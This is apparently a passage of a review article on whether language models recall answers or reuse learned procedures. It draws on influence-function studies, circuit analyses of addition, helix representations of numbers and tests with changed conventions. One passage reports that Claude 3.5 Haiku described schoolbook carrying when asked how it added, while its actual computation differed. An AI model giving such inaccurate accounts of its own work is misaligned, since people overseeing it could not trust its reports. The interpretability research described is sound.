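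The experiment did not test reasoning, and extending it to reasoning would be difficult because the method requires finding and removing the sentences that carry the target property. A procedure such as subtraction appears in many forms, including code, recipes and bank statements, and no filter could reliably remove them all. Even for facts, filtering lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. The models were also much smaller than the two that Ruis and colleagues studied.

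### Random variation and overlapping documents

Even the ideal experiment would not give a single clear answer, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents. Two runs on identical data produce different models, and removing one document may make less difference than that. It therefore makes sense to define influence as an average over many runs. Ruis and colleagues averaged five in their fine-tuning tests. Sindlinger and colleagues could run only one random seed, so some of the differences they found between patterns may be due to chance.

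A more serious problem is that influence functions can underestimate the combined effect of documents that teach the same thing. Suppose the training data in the worked example were 1, 2, 6 and 6, with a mean of 3.75. The formula predicts that removing one 6 would lower the mean to about 3.19, and the true value is 3. Adding the predicted changes for both 6s gives a mean of about 2.63, but the true value is 1.5. The error is six times as large for the pair as for one copy, because each prediction is calculated as if the other 6 were still there.

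The same applies to a procedure that thousands of pages teach. Each page may have a low score because the others would make up for its absence, but removing all of them might leave the model unable to do the task. Kowal and colleagues combine scores over clusters of related documents, which helps to identify the kinds of text that matter. Measuring what a model would lose without a cluster still requires removing the cluster and retraining.

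## What the influence studies found about reasoning

In their 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues found that highly influential passages matched the query less literally in larger models. One query was a school math problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For a model with 810 million parameters, a highly influential passage came from a court case about the clips that hold up an elevator car, which shares the word "clips" with the problem. For a model with 52 billion, a highly influential passage explained why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do. It adds up small numbers to work out averages, which is a similar kind of calculation to the one in the problem.

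For simple factual queries, the most influential passages changed less with model size. When a model completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", the 100 most influential passages often contained the necessary information, whatever the model's size. Influence was spread over many passages, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of texts. However, a passage had almost no influence if phrases related to the answer came before phrases related to the prompt. This suggests that the models learned from a text in a fairly literal way, even when its subject was only loosely related to the query.

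These observations came from selected examples. A year later, Ruis and colleagues compared reasoning with factual recall systematically.

### The comparison between facts and calculations

If a model retrieves an answer, a few training documents containing that answer should strongly influence its response to that question and have very little influence on its responses to others. If it applies a general method, many documents should each have a small influence, and the same documents should influence its responses to every question that needs the method.

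Ruis and colleagues tested two sizes of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 billion (7B) and 35 billion (35B) parameters, both pretrained on the same data. Each model received 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 reasoning questions. For the 7B model, the reasoning questions were 20 two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 - 4) * 7 and 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The 35B model received the same slope questions and 20 linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

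For each model, they also wrote 20 control questions that looked similar but contained the answer. One gives the slope of a line as -22 and asks for the slope. Another gives the name and height of the tallest mountain on the fictional planet Zog. For every question, they ranked the same sample of 5 million pretraining documents by influence on the model's full answer.

### Documents that contain the answer

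Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for the answer to each question, partly by hand and partly with a larger model whose hits they checked. Their percentages cover only questions that the model answered correctly. They found the answer for 55% of factual questions with the 7B model (11 of 20) and 30% with the 35B model (6 of 20). For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%.

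For the question about the height of Everest, the top document was a trivia list that included the question and its answer. Three more of the top seven documents also contained the answer.

The 7.4% represents two sums, and one of them is a doubtful case of recall. For (5 - 3) * 12, the second-ranked document is a set of exercises on the order of operations, one of which includes 5 - 3. The same document is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums, so its influence probably comes more from the rules for brackets than from that subtraction.

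The comparison is not quite fair, because a fact needs only one document while a calculation needs an answer to every step. Suppose step answers were as easy to find as facts, and finding one didn't affect the chance of finding another. At 55% each, the answers to both steps of a two-step sum would turn up about 30% of the time, and the answers to all three steps of a slope calculation about 17%. The 7B model's results are well below these rates. For the 35B model, a 30% chance per step gives 9% for a linear equation and 3% for a slope, so finding no answers among 40 questions is not very surprising. The evidence against answer recall therefore comes mainly from the 7B model.

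An answer could also be missing from the top 500 documents because the sample did not contain it. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the wider sample and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums in documents outside the top 500. For one sum, they found the answers to both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The second document, if anything, made the model's answer less likely.

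The difference is smaller if we count documents instead of questions. For the 7B model, 9 of 43 documents containing the answer to a reasoning step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 documents containing the answer to a factual question. The counts for the 35B model, 4 of 7 and 15 of 17, are too small to conclude much from.

### Documents that contain the method

Highly ranked documents for the slope questions often contained the slope formula. Ruis and colleagues found such a document in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. They identified 20 different such documents, of which 7 gave the method in code and 13 in mathematical notation. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line and has a separate branch for vertical lines.

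The other tasks provide less direct evidence. For two-step sums, the larger model that helped with the search classified nearly half of the top 500 documents as containing similar arithmetic on other numbers. For linear equations, it most often labelled documents as containing such equations but not solving them.

If a document helps because it contains a method, it should help about equally when the numbers in the question change. The researchers tested this by correlating the two sets of 5 million influence scores for every pair of questions. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. With the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions. Questions from different reasoning tasks mostly showed no correlation.

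Similar layout can also produce a correlation, so Ruis and colleagues found each task's highest correlation with an unrelated question and counted how many pairs within the task exceeded it.

| Task and model | Pairs above the highest unrelated correlation (of 190) | Highest correlation within the task |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step sums, 7B | 84 | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 | 0.88 |
| Slopes, 35B | 138 | 0.96 |
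| Linear equations, 35B | 34 | 0.95 |

The researchers concluded that superficial similarities mostly explain the correlations for linear equations. Layout also matters for slopes. Two slope answers that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair used the same formula and reached the same answer, -22, but one had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was only 0.55. Layout is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two control answers with almost identical wording, one about children on a bus and the other about marbles in a jar, had a correlation of only 0.38.

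Code was common among the influential documents. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, appeared in the top 50 documents for reasoning questions 50 times as often as expected from its share of the training data with the 7B model, and 62 times as often with the 35B model. Other code was about twice as common as expected further down the ranking. This doesn't establish that the models learned to reason from code, because StackExchange and other code were also overrepresented for control questions that required no reasoning, and among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely.

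### Where the results fit less well

In the 35B model, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for facts, whereas the prediction about general methods implies that it should be more evenly spread. Near the top of each ranking, influence falls roughly as a power of rank. For questions that the model answered correctly, the average exponent was -0.36 for reasoning and -0.32 for facts, so the 100th document has about 19% of the first document's influence for a reasoning question and 23% for a factual one.

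Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact in many documents to memorise it, which would spread influence over more of them. They also consider noise as a possible explanation. For the slope question with the steepest decline, the most influential document listed the times of a lunar eclipse in 1946. But they point out that noise should also affect factual questions.

The concentration is measured relative to total influence, which was usually lower per unit of information for reasoning than for facts. The researchers interpret this as weaker dependence on individual documents. That interpretation is less certain because the control questions also had higher influence than the reasoning questions. A model can answer a control question about the tallest mountain on Zog without a stored fact, since the prompt contains the mountain's name. High influence is therefore not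 a reliable sign that a model has retrieved something from its parameters.

The most influential documents also differed between the two models. On the 36 questions given to both, the average correlation between their influence scores was only 0.02, although six documents with the slope formula were in the top 100 for both. The researchers relate this to the finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models are influenced by more abstractly related text. Random error probably doesn't explain the low correlation, because scores for similar questions put to the same model can have a correlation above 0.9. An error in estimating one model's curvature could still affect all of that model's rankings.

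### Rare documents, common sums and missing sources

Ruis and colleagues raise an alternative explanation that would reverse their conclusion. The models may retrieve reasoning steps from documents so rare that the sample misses them. In that case, the sampled documents would all be relatively unimportant for reasoning, and their low influence would be weak evidence about the models' strategy.

The researchers consider this unlikely because the highly ranked documents were relevant, the scores correlated within tasks, and the control questions mostly did not show the same correlations. They also found many answers to individual steps in the sample that had little influence. This last argument works well for two-step sums but is weaker for slopes and linear equations, where they found answers to only three steps outside the top ranks.

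Grosse and colleagues provide some independent support for a sample of this size. They estimated that, for most of their queries, searching about 5 million random passages would find as many highly influential ones as a keyword search of the training data. But they studied other models and other kinds of questions, and a keyword search can miss important passages.

Very common sums create the opposite problem, because a document can get a low influence score when many others contain the same sum. A model could have memorised 7 - 4 = 3 from thousands of pages without any single page ranking highly. Everest's height is also widely repeated, yet documents containing it still reached the top of the ranking, so repetition doesn't always hide a source. But simple subtractions are probably much more common than statements about Everest.

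Another difficulty is that the scores cover the whole answer, and only a few of its tokens are results of calculations. A document could rank highly because it makes "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses" more likely, even if it doesn't affect whether the model writes 21 or 22. In the Everest answer, the mountain's name and height make up a much larger share of the text. Tracing only the digits would better test where the calculation comes from. Ruis and colleagues found that the specific numbers contributed little to the correlations, and suggest that the attention layers, which their scores leave out, may determine those numbers.

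Tests by Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the method can also miss documents that matter for facts. If the scores for Command R have the same weakness, 55% underestimates how often the 7B model relied on a document stating the fact, and the real gap between facts and reasoning may be wider. But the scores may miss documents with step answers even more often than documents with facts, which would make the real gap narrower. The difference between 55% and 7.4% is useful evidence only if the method misses both kinds of document at roughly similar rates, and neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the model recalls answers.

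### What "unlike retrieval" rules out

Ruis and colleagues call the models' approach to reasoning "unlike retrieval", using "retrieval" to mean the recall of particular answers, as in the Everest question. Their results count against answer recall, most clearly for two-step sums in the 7B model. The results fit procedure reuse best for slope questions, where documents containing the formula ranked highly and the same documents tended to be influential regardless of which points the question used.

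These findings are compatible with Chollet's view that a model retrieves small programs, such as a slope formula learned from web pages, and runs them on new inputs. They count against Kambhampati's approximate retrieval if it means rebuilding an answer from remembered steps with the same numbers, but not if it includes fetching a general method. The study is therefore better evidence about what the models might be retrieving than about whether they are retrieving.

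The lack of correlation between tasks also makes the learned methods appear less general. Finding a slope takes two subtractions and a division, and solving 5x + 21 = 91 takes one of each. If a model had learned a general procedure for subtraction, we might expect some of the same documents to matter for both tasks. Ruis and colleagues found no evidence that the models generalised from documents about one type of reasoning to another. The models may have learned a separate procedure for each type of question. Alternatively, they may use the same subtraction procedure for both tasks, but it doesn't show up in the scores because it comes from a very large number of documents or depends on the attention layers.

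All three tasks are standard school exercises that the models could already do, and neither model was a reasoning model. The results give no evidence about whether models can construct new procedures. They give little evidence about whether models can combine learned ones, because textbooks routinely combine the necessary steps. Ruis and colleagues do not rule out recall in reasoning, and they accept that a model can memorise test material that appears often enough in its training data.

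### Transfer between mathematics and code

Later work found more transfer between subjects, though in fine-tuning data. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics problems and programming tasks. They estimated how much each example influenced correct answers to the school problems in GSM8K and the Python exercises in MBPP. Examples from the same subject helped most, but many from the other subject also helped substantially. Harder mathematics problems and those that used symbols such as x were especially helpful for code.

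In a second experiment, Kou and colleagues studied something closer to a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned on about 17,000 questions with chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. Hard mathematics problems again helped with both mathematics and code, while easy programming tasks helped most with code. When the researchers replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones, accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and from 33.8% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Those gains amount to about three of the 30 AIME problems and six of the 400 LiveCodeBench problems.

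This does not contradict the missing correlation in Command R, because Kou and colleagues measured whether examples from one subject raise the average probability of correct answers in another, which can happen even if different examples matter for different questions. The transfer may also involve general habits more than mathematical methods. Passages that explored another approach after reaching a correct answer helped with both subjects, and logical connecting words were among the most influential tokens for mathematics. Kou and colleagues cut training texts at 4,096 tokens, so their scores don't cover the later parts of long chains of thought. They also traced only fine-tuning examples, so the study doesn't cover any procedures that Qwen had already learned in pretraining.

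### Checking the sources by removing them

Documents that contain a method but not the answer are plausible sources, but a high influence score alone doesn't show that learning depended on them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea for grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They trained models with about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and ranked the training sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

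Retraining from scratch without those 60,000 sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing similar random sentences did. The effect was specific to each pattern, as removing the sentences for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. Influence scores can therefore identify text that helps a model learn something the text does not directly contain. This makes it more plausible that pages with other numbers helped Command R learn arithmetic, although grammar in a very small model is a very different case.

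Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They found scores for individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over 576 regions of the pretraining data, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They sampled 5.68 million documents from these regions. Of the four multiple-choice tests they compared, two were meant to measure reasoning (SocialIQA about everyday social situations and ARC-Challenge about science), and two were meant to measure knowledge of science and social science.

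SocialIQA drew on largely different regions from the other three tests, correlating at most 0.22 with any of them. Those three correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Science reasoning therefore depended on much the same regions as the two knowledge tests, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp general divide between the sources of reasoning and facts. However, many science questions test both reasoning and factual knowledge. The calculations also used only the questions, without worked steps, so the results are not directly comparable with those for Command R.

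To check whether the influential regions mattered, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to reduce the effect of chosen text. They compared unlearning highly influential text with unlearning random text on the same topics. Unlearning the influential text lowered SocialIQA scores by a median of 1.6 percentage points more. The extra drop was about 0.2 points on each of the knowledge tests, too small to distinguish clearly from zero. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random text lowered scores slightly more.

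In a later version, Matlin and colleagues report that unlearning also had selective effects in two other models, but the important regions differed across models and training data. They call the unlearning results "partial causal validation". In Olmo 3, the results provide that validation for social reasoning but not for the science questions.

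## How a network carries out a learned procedure

Influence scores link an answer to training text, but they don't show what the network stored after training on it. For adding two numbers below 100, there are three obvious possibilities. The network could store a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs. It could store many rules of thumb that each cover some pairs, such as that two even numbers have an even sum. Or it could store an algorithm, a fixed series of steps that works for every pair, like the column addition children learn at school.

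Researchers have looked inside several models to see how they carry out learned procedures. They mostly studied sums that a model answers without written steps, so the whole calculation has to happen in a single pass through the network.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and published their account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of language models. They used a second network to represent the model's activity as features, patterns of activity that tend to respond to one recognisable property. Then they worked out which features affected which others as the model produced the answer.

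Researchers found two chains of features running in parallel when a language model adds 36 and 59. The first estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. The second chain determines the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds into one for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

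The last-digit chain works like a lookup table, which the researchers compare to the one-digit addition table many people memorize. No step in this account carries the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15. Carrying is unnecessary because the size estimate already takes both numbers into account in full.

The researchers also intervened on the features to test the diagram. A companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that inhibiting the features for the rough size of the two numbers suppressed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit chain. Inhibiting the 6 + 9 feature spread the model's answers over a range of about 5. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate and that both contribute to the answer. The account is incomplete because even the researchers' largest set of features for this model, which had 30 million, reproduced the model's activity with an error of about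 22%.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum in that conversation and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Haiku's description of the schoolbook method is therefore not evidence that it used that method.

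### The same digit feature in other settings

The Anthropic researchers found the 6 + 9 feature active in many kinds of text besides written sums, which suggests that it is more than a stored case. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that this one would end at minute 45, the sum of 6 and 39.

The 6 + 9 feature was also active in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature helps produce the date. The researchers do not know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

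The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9 by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also feed into the features that lead to 27.

Haiku therefore uses one stored digit sum for many kinds of text. If the Command R models also reuse skills this way, the lack of correlation that Ruis and colleagues found between tasks doesn't mean the models learned each task separately.

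### Rules of thumb in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier studied individual neurons in four openly available models with about 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their main method was activation patching, in which they gave a model a problem such as 226 - 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted.

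In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. So the attention layers in Llama 3 mainly move the input numbers to where they are needed, whereas Ruis and colleagues had suggested that attention layers might determine the numbers in an answer.

About 200 neurons in each of those feed-forward layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes every answer in that range more likely. For 226 - 68, several such neurons each make 158 a little more likely.

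The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95% to an average of 66%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. The model therefore depends on many overlapping rules, and it can usually still reach the right answer without one type.

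Nikankin and colleagues also examined why the model makes mistakes. On average, slightly more rule neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. They also found that the rules developed gradually during the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B. At the earliest stage when that model did arithmetic well, the rules already accounted for most of its accuracy, so there was no sign that they had replaced a table of memorised sums.

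"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The experiments show that the neurons identified with these heuristics matter to the models' answers. They are less conclusive about the absence of an algorithm, because the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and simple responses could still be parts of an organised calculation.

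### Numbers represented as helices

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that such a calculation exists. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and began with how the models represent numbers.

They found that a number's representation is close to a combination of a straight line and several circles. The line tracks the size of the number. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units, so a number a has the coordinates

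a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The circle for T = 10 tracks the last digit, and each unit on it is a turn of 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59 on this circle, start with their positions, which are 6 × 36 = 216 degrees and 9 × 36 = 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle for T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm because it resembles adding hours on a clock face.

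To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the internal state for that number with the helix version of the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 points at the most effective layer, compared with 8.3 for the complete original state. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.1. Removing the helix from the model's state hurt performance about as much as removing the whole state.

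There is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition, but weaker evidence that it uses the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found attention heads that move the two helices to the last position, feed-forward layers whose output increasingly resembles the helix of the sum, and later layers that turn this helix into an answer. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. The helix of the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix explained GPT-J's behaviour less well than the statistical summary did.

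### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues say that models add without an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they use one. Their findings differ less than their conclusions do. For example, Nikankin and colleagues classify a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as a rule of thumb, but Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave, because its activity repeats each time the sum increases by ten.

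The Anthropic companion paper reports rules of thumb like those of Nikankin and colleagues, and it describes the model's two paths as low-precision and high-precision versions of the Clock method. It also reports important features that waves can't describe, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, so the helix is unlikely to be the complete explanation.

The groups still disagree about whether combining many partial results into an answer should count as an algorithm. Better evidence about how the layers combine the two numbers might help, but the disagreement is partly about what "algorithm" means. None of the three accounts involves a table of whole sums.

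### Carrying in longer sums

All these studies used numbers small enough to enter the model as single tokens. An estimate and a last digit are enough to work out 36 + 59, but they would not determine the middle digits of a long sum, which column addition finds by carrying from one column to the next.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on multiplication builds an explicit internal representation of the carry if the numbers are in a suitable format. According to the paper, this is consistent with the rules of thumb found in large models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically. Large models may also keep track of carries in some tasks. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when language models add several numbers at once, their internal states for the same digit split into groups according to the carry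 from the previous column.

Errors on long sums give some indirect evidence. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), every leading model tested did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake, misaligning the numbers and carrying wrongly when the digits in a column added up to 9 or 10, together made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

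The borderline mistakes largely fit a fixed chance p of an error at each close carry, so the chance of getting all n close carries right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, a sum with 20 close carries would be correct about 67% of the time. A person who knows column addition but sometimes slips would produce the same pattern. So would a model that estimates whether a column reaches 10, since the estimate would be least reliable near 10.

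### Separating memorised text from reasoning in the weights

The addition studies start from one task and look for the parts of the network that perform it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead removed part of a network and checked which tasks it then did worse on.

Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, the curvature approximation from the influence studies, to sort directions in a model's weights. A small change to the weights in the wrong direction can ruin the model's recall of a memorised passage. But different passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions has low curvature when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that many inputs share have higher average curvature. When the researchers removed the flatter directions from three late feed-forward layers of the 7-billion-parameter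 OLMo 2, its exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic relied on the weights used for memorisation, and the edit damaged it even more than factual recall. In a problem about three cities with 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and got the number for each city right, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. The edit left the method intact but broke one calculation within it, so a single answer can depend on both kinds of weights.

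Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or may calculate them with precise structures, such as a helix, that few other tasks use. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The circuit studies make the second more plausible, although they examined other models. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and calculation may simply be easier to disrupt than other tasks, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

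One of the logical reasoning tests used an invented language, similar to pig Latin, with its rules in the prompt. A model can do well on such a test without recalling many specific facts, but it must still have learned how to follow rules, and that ability is also stored in its weights.

### What training on simple algorithms leaves behind

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for reusable structures by controlling what a network learned first. They pretrained very small networks on sequences generated by simple rules, such as repeating a string, deleting repeated symbols or matching brackets. They then trained the networks on different tasks, including addition, sorting and finding an item in a long sequence.

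To locate what the networks had learned, the researchers copied only some of the pretrained layers into a new network, gave the other layers random weights, and trained the whole network on the new task. After pretraining on repetition, copying all the weights gave 18.8% accuracy at finding an item, while copying only the attention layers gave 99.0%. The feed-forward layers had apparently learned something specific to repetition that interfered with the new task. But for addition with the digits in reverse order, the feed-forward layers were often more useful.

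The researchers also combined attention layers from a network trained to delete repeated symbols with feed-forward layers from one trained on a cellular automaton, a simple rule for updating a row of ones and zeros. After further training, the combined network averaged at least 80% on each of the four tasks compared, while each source network failed on at least one.

Shinnick and colleagues tested whether pretraining helped only by giving the weights a better overall size. They shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit disappeared for addition and for finding an item, though some remained for sorting.

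These networks had as few as two layers, and some results varied widely between runs. All of them needed further training before they could do the new task. Pretraining had therefore left them with a structure that made a new procedure easier to learn, rather than a complete procedure ready for use.

### Several steps within one pass

In a procedure with several steps, each step depends on the result of the one before. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues on a network trained to find paths through a tree. Certain attention heads moved information up the tree by one level per layer, so the network could follow several branches in a single pass. Early layers also computed several partial paths in parallel, before the network had selected one. Chess-playing networks also look ahead. The number of layers limits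 how many sequential steps a model can carry out in one pass, but models can get around this limit by writing their steps down.

The evidence for large general models is less detailed. The same review covers work by Yang and colleagues, who propose a three-stage mechanism for abstract reasoning in language models. It involves variable binding, which links an item to a placeholder so that one rule can apply to many items. Such a mechanism would be close to a procedure with open slots for its values.

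*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examined GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small model, on 100 questions that require combining two facts. Early feed-forward layers seemed to retrieve the first fact, a later group may have combined the two, and the last layers passed the result on. The paper is tentative about the middle stage, which matters most for reasoning. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), still describes the mechanisms of multi-step reasoning as elusive.

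### How far a lookup can reach

Whether a lookup table inside a network supports the view that the model only retrieves depends on what the table contains. A table of whole sums works only for the sums it contains. A table of one-digit sums has 100 entries, or 200 if each entry also specifies whether there is a carry from the previous column. If the network can also pass the carry to the next column, those 200 entries are enough to add numbers of any length. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any training data could contain.

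Circuit studies can show whether a network has stored a whole problem or only its parts, and interventions can show whether those parts produce the answer. For 36 + 59 in Haiku, the evidence favours the view that the network stored only the parts. Haiku is therefore better described as reusing a procedure than as recalling the answer, even if the sum and its answer appear on thousands of web pages. The result also fits Chollet's store of small programs better than a store of remembered completions.

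Which problems a model can solve with such parts depends on how it combines them. Combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit works for adding two-digit numbers, while carrying works for numbers of any length if the model does it reliably.

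## What happens when a familiar procedure meets unfamiliar inputs

Researchers test how far a learned procedure generalizes by keeping the method fixed and changing something else, such as the names in a problem, its numbers, its length, or a convention like the number base. The feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 6 + 9, for instance, produces a sum ending in 5, which is right only in decimal notation.

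In base 9, the number after 8 is written 10, and column addition works as usual except that a column carries at nine. To add 27 + 35, we start with the right-hand column, where 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left-hand column gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A model that recalled the decimal answer would write 62. A model that reused a procedure for adding might also write 62 if the procedure had decimal digit sums built into it. A procedure that took the base as an input would give 63. A model could also get 63 by combining three procedures: converting the numbers to decimal (25 and 32), adding them to get 57, and converting back.

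| What changes | If the model recalls answers | If the model reuses a general procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Names and wording | Accuracy may fall, because the text no longer matches | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Numbers | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy stays about the same if the arithmetic is no harder |
| Length | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls as slips accumulate |
| Convention | The model gives the usual answer | Accuracy holds only if the procedure allows for the change |

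If language models rely on approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati argues, their accuracy should decline gradually as problems become less like the training text. Accuracy could decline in the same way if a model had practised a procedure mainly on common cases, so the size and pattern of a drop matter more than whether one occurs.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models are less accurate at arithmetic with numbers that were rarer in their training text, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models, all trained on a public collection of text in which the researchers could count how often each number appeared. After giving the models two solved examples, they asked them to multiply a number below 100 by a number from 1 to 50. GPT-J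 got 35.9% right on average, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers than for the least common tenth. For addition, its average was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points.

Common numbers are often small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. A frequency effect also doesn't show that a model looks up its answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found that GPT-J uses a helix to add, and it may run the same calculation on every number but represent the rarer ones less accurately. People's performance also depends on practice, and someone who hesitates over 7 × 8 but not 5 × 5 may still know how to multiply.

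In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared common and rare versions of tasks that are about equally difficult. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The prompt named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on each of the three most common shifts in web text (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% on each of the other 22.

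GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Reversal itself was not the difficulty, because GPT-4 sorted number lists about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), both of which are common.

When decoding failed, GPT-4 often wrote a fluent but wrong sentence, as we would expect if it were filling in likely text. For example, it decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". With one simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages that were likely word sequences and 13% of those that were unlikely. Guessing alone is a poor explanation for even the 13%, because a whole string of unlikely words is very hard to guess. GPT-4 seems to have had a working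 procedure specific to a few particular shifts, and to have filled the gaps with likely text.

### Changing a convention

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on 11 tasks with altered conventions. For example, they asked models to run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on addition when asked to think step by step.

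| Base | No worked examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
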